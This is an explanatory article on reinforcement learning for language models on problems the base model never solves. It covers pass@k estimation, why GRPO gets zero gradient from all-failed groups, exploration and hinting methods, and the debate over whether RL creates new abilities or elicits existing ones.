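# Reinforcement learning on tasks the base model never solves

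## What does it mean for a model never to solve a task?

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use RL to make their models better at mathematics, programming and other work whose results a computer can check.

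In its usual form, RL trains a model by rewarding correct answers among the model's own attempts. If the model never solves a problem, this training has no correct answers to reinforce. Researchers study such problems because the hardest ones are often those developers most want their models to learn, and because they seem to offer a way to test whether RL gives a model new abilities or only brings out abilities it already had.

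### Pre-training, rollouts and rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one and adds it to the text. Developers first shape these probabilities by pre-training the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the resulting model a base model. RL researchers use the term more loosely for whatever model an RL run starts from.

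Post-training then refines the model. One form, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce example answers from a chosen dataset. Another is RL, in which the reward can come from human preferences, usually through a second model that predicts them. For tasks with checkable answers, the reward can instead come from a simple program that checks them. *Tulu 3* (2024), a description of how to post-train open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the second method. All major general-purpose models now go through RL to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

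For example, in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) sampled 16 complete attempts at each training question from the current model and updated the model after every 32 questions, or 512 attempts. On mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a rule compared that answer with the known one. On programming problems, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. The model also earned a separate reward for laying out its response correctly.

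A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. An outcome reward is a score of 1 or 0 that an automatic check gives to the finished rollout. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard form, in which the reward is 1 if and only if the final answer is exactly correct, and the goal of training is to maximise the average reward over problems and rollouts. The reward does not depend on the reasoning before the answer, so a rollout of thousands of tokens that goes wrong only in its last line gets the same 0 as a page of gibberish.

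The algorithm uses these scores to update the model, broadly by making correct rollouts more probable and incorrect ones less so. Ordinary RL can reinforce only what the current model has sampled. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the example answers can come from a textbook, a person or a stronger model, so the dataset may contain solutions that the model in training would never write.

### Counting successes with pass@k

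A model that samples its tokens can give different answers to the same question, so one failure is weak evidence that it can't solve the question. Researchers therefore measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts solves the problem. If a single rollout succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show a programming problem that their model Codex solved with probability 0.005. The formula gives a pass@100 of about 39% for that problem.

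In practice p is unknown and has to come from a sample. Chen and colleagues drew n rollouts per problem, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones, and estimated

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k rollouts that contain no success. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share that contain at least one.

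If one of 128 rollouts is correct, the estimate of pass@16 is the probability that 16 rollouts picked at random from the 128 include the correct one, which is 16/128, or 12.5%. Putting the observed success rate, p = 1/128, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 11.8% instead. Chen and colleagues show that this second method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If no rollout is correct, both methods give 0 for every k up to the number of rollouts.

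On a benchmark, researchers average pass@k over all the problems. At k = 1 the average is ordinary accuracy. At large k it comes closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all, and Yue and colleagues use it this way, counting a problem as solvable if any of the k rollouts passes the check. Pass@k at large k is a poor guide to usefulness, since a user without an answer key cannot tell which of 1,000 answers is right.

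Guessing and sampling settings both complicate the use of pass@k to measure what a model can solve. When the answer is a small whole number, enough rollouts will hit it by accident despite faulty reasoning, which is why Yue and colleagues read some of the successful mathematics rollouts by hand. Code that must pass a whole set of tests is much harder to guess. Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings, particularly the temperature, which controls how varied the sampled tokens are. For one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied rollouts make it more likely that at least one is right.

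### Zero probability, rare success and no success seen

"The model never solves this task" can mean that its probability of success is zero, that success is possible but too rare to find with the available compute, or that none of the rollouts someone sampled was correct. Only the third is an observation, and it is what experimenters have when they report a zero pass rate. That result is consistent with a task that is impossible for the model, a very low success rate, or bad luck. For example, if one rollout in 1,000 is correct, a sample of 128 will contain no success about 88% of the time.

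A language model almost never has exactly zero chance of solving a task. The network computes a score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. An exponential is always greater than zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every finite string of tokens, including a perfect solution to a problem far beyond the model. That probability can be extremely small. If a solution is 500 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one half, the probability of that exact string is below one in 10^150. Other strings may also count as correct, but they seldom raise the chance of success enough to matter on a hard problem. As Yue and colleagues remark, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce the right reasoning if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically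 large.

A model's probability of solving a task can be exactly zero, usually because of the sampling program. Many experimenters use a setting called top-p, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability, and discards the rest. With the share at 95%, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, a solution that needs a discarded token cannot appear, even though the network gave that token a nonzero probability. A length limit also rules out any solution that exceeds it. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a question's success probability by the distribution that remains after temperature and truncation.

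Definitions based on unlimited sampling are too broad, because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines the capability boundary of an agent, a model that can use tools such as a search engine, as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Taken literally, and if sampling isn't truncated, that set includes nearly every problem whose answer the model can write down, both before and after training. In practice, the paper counts the problems solved within 64 attempts, which is a sensible measure with a fixed sampling budget.

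The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. A model's effective support is the set of solutions it produces often enough to turn up within a feasible sampling budget. Qu (2026) uses nearly the same phrase in *Primitives and Paths*. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write of "accessible support" and picture it as a landscape. Some behaviours lie in basins, where ordinary sampling finds them reliably. Others lie in tails and appear only after many attempts. Still others sit behind barriers, because reaching them takes a series of improbable steps. Li and Liu do not claim that there is one correct way to measure accessible support, and a sharp boundary would be surprising because the landscape depends on the model, the sampling settings, the checker and the budget.

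The budget deserves attention because training and testing rarely share one. DeepSeek's run went through its questions about 1.6 times at 16 rollouts each, or some 26 rollouts per question on average. A solution that appears once in 1,000 rollouts has under a 3% chance of showing up in 26. In a test with 16,384 rollouts, the largest number that Wu and colleagues used, it would almost certainly appear. The same solution is then within effective support for the tester and, on most questions of that difficulty, outside it for the training run. (The sum assumes that the probability stays put. Training on other questions may move it.)

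A model can also score zero because the checker rejects correct answers. Wu and colleagues evaluated models on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, and found that the base model often wrote its answers in a form the checker did not accept. On factorisation problems, for instance, it tended to write repeated factors as a power, but the checker required them to be multiplied out. Wu and colleagues had to rewrite the prompts and widen the rules for extracting answers to make the scores meaningful.

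### Elicitation and skill acquisition

There are two rival explanations for why RL raises a model's score. One is elicitation, in which training makes more likely something the base model could already produce. The other is skill acquisition, in which the model gains a procedure that the base model could not carry out within any feasible sampling budget.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before or now consistently solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a model that goes from 30% to 60%, which could happen either way. They point out that if RL extends what a model can do, better exploration methods are worth developing, but if it mostly adds reliability, the base model sets the limit and the effort should go into pre-training and data.

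Elicitation has a simple mathematical form. RL objectives often include a penalty for straying from the base model. Li and Liu give the distribution that best balances reward against that penalty: each answer's old probability is multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, every correct answer becomes more likely relative to every wrong one by the same factor. With a factor of 20,000, a base model's success rate of one in 1,000 rollouts rises to about 95%, while a rate of one in a trillion rises to one in 50 million, too small a change to notice. An answer with probability exactly zero stays at zero.

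The formula describes an ideal end point and leaves out two features of real training. First, a run can reinforce a correct answer only after sampling it, so rare solutions are harder to reach than the formula implies. Second, the formula treats each problem separately, but a network uses the same weights for all problems, so training on one changes the rollouts on others. The model could therefore gain abilities that no reweighting of its answers to a single problem would produce.

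The best-known argument for elicitation comes from Yue and colleagues, who found that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when k is large. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) frame the opposing possibility as two testable questions: whether RL can teach a model a procedure it could not previously execute, and whether the model can then apply that procedure to problems unlike those in training.

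Tasks with a zero pass rate offer a way to test the two accounts against each other. If RL only amplifies existing abilities, a model should keep failing a task on which the base model shows no success, because there is nothing to amplify. If the trained model does solve the task, including fresh examples of it, the natural conclusion is that training built a new ability. Sun and colleagues look for problem families with no success in 128 attempts. Their main one adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes, into a programming language they invented, so that solutions in that language cannot have appeared in the pre-training data. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses a plainer task, finding the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given tip, with ten branches of ten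 nodes each. This task requires almost no knowledge of the world, and its difficulty is easy to adjust. In any such test, a count of zero does not by itself show that the base model lacks the ability.

Studies also differ in how much training the "base" model had received before the run began. DeepSeek-AI started its R1-Zero run from a model fresh from pre-training, and Yue and colleagues did the same for mathematics, but many studies start later. Prakash and Buvanesh use Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba that had already been instruction-tuned, meaning post-trained to follow users' requests. Sun and colleagues use a larger instruction-tuned model from the same family, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Wu and colleagues start their main comparison from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the output of its much larger, RL-trained R1. When that model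 shows a skill after further RL, the skill may come from pre-training, from R1's worked answers or from the new run.

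## Why does RL learn nothing when every attempt fails?

Most RL algorithms for language models compare the grades of several attempts at the same problem. When every attempt gets the same grade, the problem contributes nothing to the update.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is one of the most widely used of these algorithms. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each rollout's actual reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network. It samples a group of rollouts on the same problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per question in its original run, and many later runs use 8 or 16.

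### The arithmetic of a failed group

Suppose the G rollouts in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G. GRPO gives rollout i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token in the rollout shares this number. Leaving aside some refinements, the algorithm then changes the model's weights in the direction

(1/G) Σ_i A_i × (average over the tokens of rollout i of ∇ log π),

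where π is the probability that the model gave the token and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would raise it fastest. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely.

With outcome rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages in a group of G rollouts depend only on the number of successes, c. The mean reward is c/G and the standard deviation is √(c(G − c))/G, so each success gets an advantage of √((G − c)/c) and each failure gets −√(c/(G − c)). If one rollout in 16 succeeds, its advantage is √15, or about 3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. If eight succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a large weight, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among GRPO's biases. Without this division, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO, a single success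 in 16 gets about 0.94 and each failure about −0.06.

In an all-fail group, c is 0 and every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is 0 − 0. The standard deviation is also 0, which is why implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator. The advantage is then zero for every rollout, and so is the sum that updates the weights. A higher learning rate can't help, because it multiplies zero. Giving wrong answers a lower score can't help either. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores them −1 instead of 0, but the mean of an all-fail group is then also −1, so every numerator is still zero.

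The failures may be quite different from one another. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failed rollouts in which the model could run code. In four, the model used up its 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth was cut off after one failed call. In the other three, the model ran code until it reached the eight-turn limit and settled on a flawed algorithm. A teacher would respond to each of these mistakes differently, but GRPO gives all eight rollouts an advantage of zero.

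Two other loss terms can still update the model when every attempt in a group fails. Many GRPO runs include a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, and some add an entropy bonus for spreading probability over more tokens. Neither depends on whether an answer is right. The KL penalty pulls the model back towards the base model, and its gradient is also zero at the first step, when the two models are identical.

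### How often every rollout fails

If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all G of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For groups of 16 this gives:

| Success probability per rollout | Chance that all 16 fail | Average number of groups needed for one with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 6.7 |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 63 |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 625 |

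When each attempt has a success probability p of 0.001, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only about 1.6% of the time. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when p is small, the chance of a useful group is roughly G × p, where G is the group size. Doubling the group size therefore roughly doubles the chance of a success, but it also doubles the compute required.

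Smaller groups lower scores, although all-fail groups are probably only part of the reason. *DiffGate* (2026) retrained models with 4 rollouts per problem instead of 16, and GRPO's accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 percentage points across four settings, and by 3.3 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on mathematics. DiffGate's own method, which still gets guidance from a teacher model when every rollout fails, lost 1.2 points on average. Smaller groups also give noisier averages, which may explain much of the loss the two methods share.

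All-fail groups are common in real training sets. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. With 32 attempts per problem and up to 16,000 tokens per attempt, the model produced a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of problems had no correct rollout during GRPO runs on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

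Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *EP-GRPO*, from a GRPO run with eight rollouts per group on MATH, a collection of competition problems. In 9,922 of 16,882 training steps (58.77%), all the rewards in a group were the same. This count includes groups in which every rollout was correct, so it overstates how often the model failed completely. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. Yu and colleagues conclude that the issue does not go away with training, but some of the rise may come from problems the model had learned to solve reliably. The DAPO researchers saw the number of all-correct groups rise steadily in their own training.

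Long tasks make this problem worse, because an agent has more chances to go wrong before the single check at the end. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, trained agents to fix software. One of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 84 turns per attempt. Another, based on Qwen3-8B, solved 8.1% of a fixed set of initially failed tasks after GRPO training.

### Throwing the failed problems away

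A common response is to drop these groups. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards every problem whose rollouts are all wrong or all right and keeps drawing new problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. DAPO trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, with 16 rollouts per problem and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. Adding dynamic sampling, the last of several changes, raised the score from 42% to 50%.

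An all-fail group contributes nothing to the update, so dynamic sampling replaces it with a group from a problem that does provide a learning signal. This makes training more efficient on problems the model sometimes solves, but it doesn't help the model solve the others. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the method because, when every problem gets the same number of rollouts, the hardest are almost certain to be discarded, and training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. Dynamic sampling also wastes the rollouts on discarded problems. If 35% of problems yield no success, filling a batch takes about 1.5 times as many problems.

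Reinforce-Ada instead gives hard problems more rollouts. Zhang, Han and colleagues similarly draw eight rollouts per problem, then give each problem without a success two more at a time until a rollout succeeds or the shared budget runs out. This raised the proportion of problems with at least one success by 26%. The approach suits problems that the model solves once in 50 or 100 attempts. A problem it solves once in a million attempts would need a million rollouts on average.

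For problems that still have no successes, Zhang, Han and colleagues replace the observed success rate of zero with a slightly higher estimate, (c + 1)/(n + 2) for c successes in n rollouts. After 16 failures, the estimate is 1/18. Each failure now scores below the expected rate and gets a negative advantage, so the gradient is no longer zero. But this only makes the sampled failures less likely. The probability they lose goes to whatever else the model tends to write, which is mostly other wrong answers when the problem is far too hard for the model.

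### Four algorithms on a star graph

Several algorithms seem better suited to this situation because they grade individual steps or reward variety. Prakash and Buvanesh tested three of them, along with Dr. GRPO, on their star-graph task. The model must find the path from the centre of a network to the tip of one branch. The prompt lists the network's connections as pairs of numbers in jumbled order, and the checker accepts only the exact path.

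The hard version, Degree-10-Path-10, has ten branches of ten nodes each. A model that could trace a branch without error would find the correct path one time in ten by picking a branch at random. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct found no correct path during training, which suggests that it couldn't reliably trace a branch.

Each run sampled five rollouts per problem and lasted up to 1,000 iterations or 24 hours. Prakash and Buvanesh extended training about fivefold for the two methods that grade steps, whose iterations were slower. All four methods finished with a success rate of zero.

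Dr. GRPO failed as the arithmetic predicts: all five rewards were 0, and so were all five advantages.

VinePPO estimates how much each step of a solution helped. At each point in the reasoning, it samples several continuations (three, in this experiment). The value of that point is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and a step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. If one of three continuations succeeds before a step and two of three succeed after it, the step's advantage is +1/3. This gives more detailed feedback than a single grade for the whole rollout, but each value is still a success rate. On the hard graph, no continuation succeeded from any point, so every step's advantage was zero.

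Progress rewards use the same difference in value but measure it with a different model, called the prover. A step earns credit if it makes the prover more likely to finish the task. With a prover derived from the base model, the values were again all zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two provers that could do the task. One had trained on graphs with five branches of five nodes and solved about 65% of the hard graphs. The other had trained on a mixture of both sizes and solved about 85%. About 50% to 60% of steps now had nonzero advantages, at least early in training, but the model still learned nothing useful. Its responses often degenerated into repeated words or characters that filled the available space. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained, so steps that helped a prover did not help the model. If so, feedback must be nonzero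 and also favor steps that the model can carry out.

Best-of-N-aware training changes the goal. Instead of asking for every rollout to be correct, it maximises the chance that at least one of N is correct, in the hope that the model will try more varied approaches. The method weights correct and incorrect rollouts according to the probability of failure, f:

weight of a correct rollout = N f^(N−1) / (1 − f^N)

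weight of an incorrect rollout = N (1 − f^(N−1)) / (1 − f^N), with a negative sign in the update.

As f approaches 1, the weight on a correct rollout grows without limit, but when every attempt fails there are no correct rollouts to weight. The weight on an incorrect rollout approaches N − 1, which is 7 for the N = 8 that Prakash and Buvanesh used. The update then only makes the failed rollouts less likely. Even after they capped the weights at 3, training with a weak KL penalty was unstable, and the responses turned into repeated characters. A stronger penalty that faded during training kept the responses stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

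The same four implementations all worked on Degree-3-Path-3, a small graph with three branches of three nodes that the base model already solved about 20% of the time. VinePPO even needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO. Prakash and Buvanesh had to write some of the methods themselves, but these successes make a programming error an unlikely explanation for the failures on the large graph. The experiment covers only one small model and one artificial task, and five rollouts per problem is a narrow search. The model did learn the large graph once Prakash and Buvanesh added easier graphs to the training data, with the algorithm unchanged, so the task was not beyond its capacity to learn.

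### Encouraging exploration on hard mathematics

RL researchers have long dealt with rare rewards by encouraging the system to explore, or try things it would not normally do. Qu and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on mathematics problems, again with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They took problems from DAPO-Math-17K and two other collections and kept only those the model failed in all 128 rollouts. They allowed each rollout up to 32,000 tokens so that few would fail merely by running out of space.

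Even this strict filter lets through some problems that the model can occasionally solve. When Qu and colleagues evaluated the base model on the hard problems again, it got 0.57% of attempts right, and its pass@16 was 7.42%. Their experiments therefore test cases where success is very rare, and ordinary RL eventually earned some reward on about 6% of the problems.

They first added an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. The share of problems with at least one success in eight rollouts stayed close to that of ordinary RL. The model's entropy rose sharply early in training and stayed high, so its choice of tokens became more and more random. Random variation is a poor way to find a long solution, since it also introduces mistakes into steps that the model used to get right.

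Next they loosened a limit called clipping. GRPO, like PPO, stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the probability has grown by a set fraction, usually 20%, in one round of updates. The DAPO researchers pointed out that this restrains rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. They raised the upper limit to 28% as one of a series of changes to the 32-billion-parameter model, and its AIME score rose from 36% to 38% at that step. On Qu and colleagues' hard problems, a higher limit didn't make any more problems solvable, and it too drove up entropy.

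Qu and colleagues attribute the rise in entropy to the updates that follow a rare success. One or a few updates cannot shift enough probability onto the whole successful rollout. Some of its tokens gain much more than others, often words such as "Wait" or "maybe" that mark a change of direction and can be followed by almost anything. This spreads probability away from the model's usual outputs without teaching it the new solution. Looser clipping does nothing in an all-fail group because no rollout has a positive advantage.

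The third approach was to train directly for pass@k, using a method from Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. For n rollouts of which c are correct, the method assigns these rewards:

correct rollout: k/n

incorrect rollout: (k/n) × (the probability that k − 1 rollouts drawn from the other n − 1 include a success).

An incorrect rollout therefore receives credit for belonging to sets that contain a correct one. With k = 8 and one success in 16 rollouts, the success receives 0.5 and each failure receives 0.5 × 7/15, or about 0.23. With no successes, the probability in the second line is zero, so every reward is zero and the gradient vanishes, as in GRPO.

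Qu and colleagues found that raising k lowered both the success rate of single attempts and the share of problems solved. They argue that when an attempt succeeds, sharing its credit with the failed attempts reduces the contrast between them and slows learning.

Walder and Karkhanis had better results with the same method. They trained Google's open model Gemma 2 9B on the easier public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. With ordinary training, the model stalled after solving 12% of the training puzzles at least once. Training for pass@8 raised this to 84%, and accuracy on new puzzles rose from 2% to about 27%. With an entropy bonus, the model solved only 25% of the training puzzles, even at the best of several strengths.

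The two results are compatible if the starting success rates differ, as they seem to. Ordinary training on the ARC puzzles did find some successes, and training for pass@k may have kept the model from settling too soon on the few approaches that had worked. On Qu and colleagues' problems, the model had far fewer successful approaches to preserve. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

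### Why success has to come first

All these algorithms depend on the same quantity. Let p be the model's probability of solving a problem. A standard result in RL gives its gradient, the change in the weights that would raise p fastest:

∇p = p × (average of ∇ log π over correct rollouts),

where π is now the probability of a whole rollout. Incorrect rollouts drop out because their reward is 0. The formula contains two separate obstacles.

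When the success rate p is small, the factor p in front makes the gradient tiny, even with unlimited samples. Training for pass@k multiplies the gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is close to k when p is small. With k = 8, the gradient is about eight times as large, which helps at a success rate of one in 100 but makes almost no difference at one in a billion.

A different objective can remove this factor. When maximising the logarithm of p, for example, the gradient is the average over correct rollouts, however rare they are. But a training run has to estimate this average from correct rollouts, and it has none. Failed attempts do rule out the answers the model has tried. However, a hard problem has far more wrong answers than any run could rule out, so eliminating a few thousand barely narrows the search for a right one.

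A model can learn quickly after its first success. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on a single hard problem, they often saw no reward until one rollout happened to succeed. The model then soon learned to solve the problem consistently, partly because GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage.

Many recent methods therefore treat all-fail groups separately and bring in information from outside the model's own attempts. *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO when at least one rollout succeeds. When all fail, it trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the correct solution. Average accuracy on a set of science questions was 70.3%, against 56.7% with GRPO alone. Hou and colleagues had a much larger model write a short section at a chosen point in a failed attempt, then let the model being trained continue from there. With this method, their model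 solved 18.9% of the software tasks it had failed at the start, against 8.1% with GRPO.

A problem that yields no rewards at first may yield some later, because updates from other problems can change the model's chances of solving it, as GRPO's 8.1% illustrates. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary RL on the hard problems alone raised the share of correct attempts from 0.57% to 13.55%, and pass@16 from 7.42% to 32.89%. The model could probably solve some of those problems occasionally from the start, and it may have become able to solve others as it learned from the rest.

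## Does longer or broader training enlarge the set of problems a model can solve?

An RL run that yields no reward on a problem may yield some with more steps, more rollouts or practice on other kinds of problems. These changes require more compute but no new method. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether such changes let a model solve problems that its base model could not.

### Base models catch up with enough attempts

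Yue and colleagues compared RL-trained models with their base models, giving both up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Most of the trained models came from an open project, SimpleRLZoo, which had used GRPO on two mathematics datasets, MATH and the easier GSM8K. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

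The RL-trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then passed them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. Models trained with two stronger RL recipes, DAPO and Oat-Zero, led by as much as 30% on AIME 2024 at k = 1 but lost that lead at large k. The pattern was the same for programming problems and mathematics problems with diagrams.

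Each base model and its RL-trained version also tended to solve the same problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In one block of about 50 programming problems, another RL-trained model solved 20 and its base model solved 23. Only one of the 20 was a problem the base model had not solved. Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' results. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those with a success rate below 5%, and found at least one sound solution from the base model for 24 of 25.

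Yue and colleagues also tracked a single training run over time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, sampling eight rollouts each time a problem came up, and held out 821 similar problems for testing.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
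| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, but the share that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. By step 450, the run had sampled about 230 rollouts per training problem, close to the 256 attempts in the test. The model therefore had a fair chance of earning some reward in training on most of the problems the base model could solve in the test.

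The losses are small, though, and took time to appear. At 150 steps, three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried had a slightly higher pass@256 on new problems than the base model. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight also improved pass@128, but not enough to match the base model. A run of 450 steps is also short, and critics argue that the kind of mathematics used leaves RL little to learn.

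Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29.

This is good evidence of elicitation on those problems, but the base model already solved them 23.5% of the time on average, so ordinary GRPO had plenty of correct rollouts to reinforce. The experiment can't show what RL does on problems where the base model produces no correct rollouts.

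Du and colleagues mostly studied how RL changes the internal activity of a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The features that grew most during RL marked arithmetic operators, step breaks and the boundaries of formulas. Adding these features to the base model's activity raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the RL-trained model. Accuracy without the format requirement changed much less, so most of the early gain came from better formatting.

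After 2,000 further training steps, accuracy without the format requirement rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. A short experiment can therefore make RL's effects look more superficial than they are.

### The invisible leash

Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why RL might not enlarge the set of problems a model can solve. Rewards can't reinforce a solution with a probability of exactly zero, so by their theorem, the base model could already produce every correct solution that the trained model can. As k grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k therefore can't exceed the base model's.

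The theorem assumes exact zeros and strictly on-policy training, in which every rollout comes from the current model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions rarely hold, since a softmax produces no exact zeros. They therefore replace zero with a small cutoff, such as 0.0001, and ask how far a single update can lift a solution that starts below it. Their bound is

new probability ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × m × (τ + √(2δ)).

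Here γ is the share of the update that comes from deliberate exploration, and m is the factor by which the reward multiplies a correct answer's weight. The small number τ is a threshold for the tail of the distribution, and δ is a limit on how far the model has already moved from the base model, measured by KL divergence.

The bound is tight only when training has hardly changed the model. With no exploration, m = 2.7, τ = 0.0001 and a divergence of just 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.38, thousands of times the cutoff. So the inequality explains why RL that barely changes the model would leave rare solutions rare, but it doesn't show that a long run must do so.

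The leash also doesn't explain why coverage shrinks. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k can't fall for any k in the ideal case, where the reward multiplies the weight of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor. But over 300 steps of DAPO training on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they found that pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, attribute such losses to interference between problems, which share one set of weights. For a small learning rate η, an update on rollout y changes the log-probability of a solution y′ to another problem by about

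η × A × K,

where A is the advantage of y and K is the dot product of the two gradients, ∇ log π(y) and ∇ log π(y′). If A is positive and K negative, rewarding the first solution makes the second less likely. Problems with frequent successes supply most of the rewarded rollouts, so they pull the model towards their own solutions, and rarer solutions to other problems lose out.

Nguyen and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The base model's correct solutions became less likely during training, and after about 300 steps pass@256, averaged over four benchmarks, fell below the base model's. They then trained only on problems with low success rates and added a penalty that preserved earlier behaviour. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@k at large k rose throughout this training. The decline therefore depends at least partly on which problems are used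 for training, and a run can be designed to avoid it.

### Three weeks of training on five kinds of task

The main case for long training comes from NVIDIA. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs. The training data held about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The logic puzzles covered 96 types from Reasoning Gym.

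When the team extended its first stage unchanged, scores on competitive programming dropped sharply. One cause of stalled progress was the KL penalty, which pulls the model towards a fixed reference copy. The penalty keeps outputs varied and training stable, but as the model improves and moves away from the copy, it grows until it dominates the updates. To fix this, the team periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients. Over a sequence of eight runs, these resets let the model move much further from its starting point than a fixed reference would have allowed.

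Average scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in following instructions and 54.8 on the logic puzzles.

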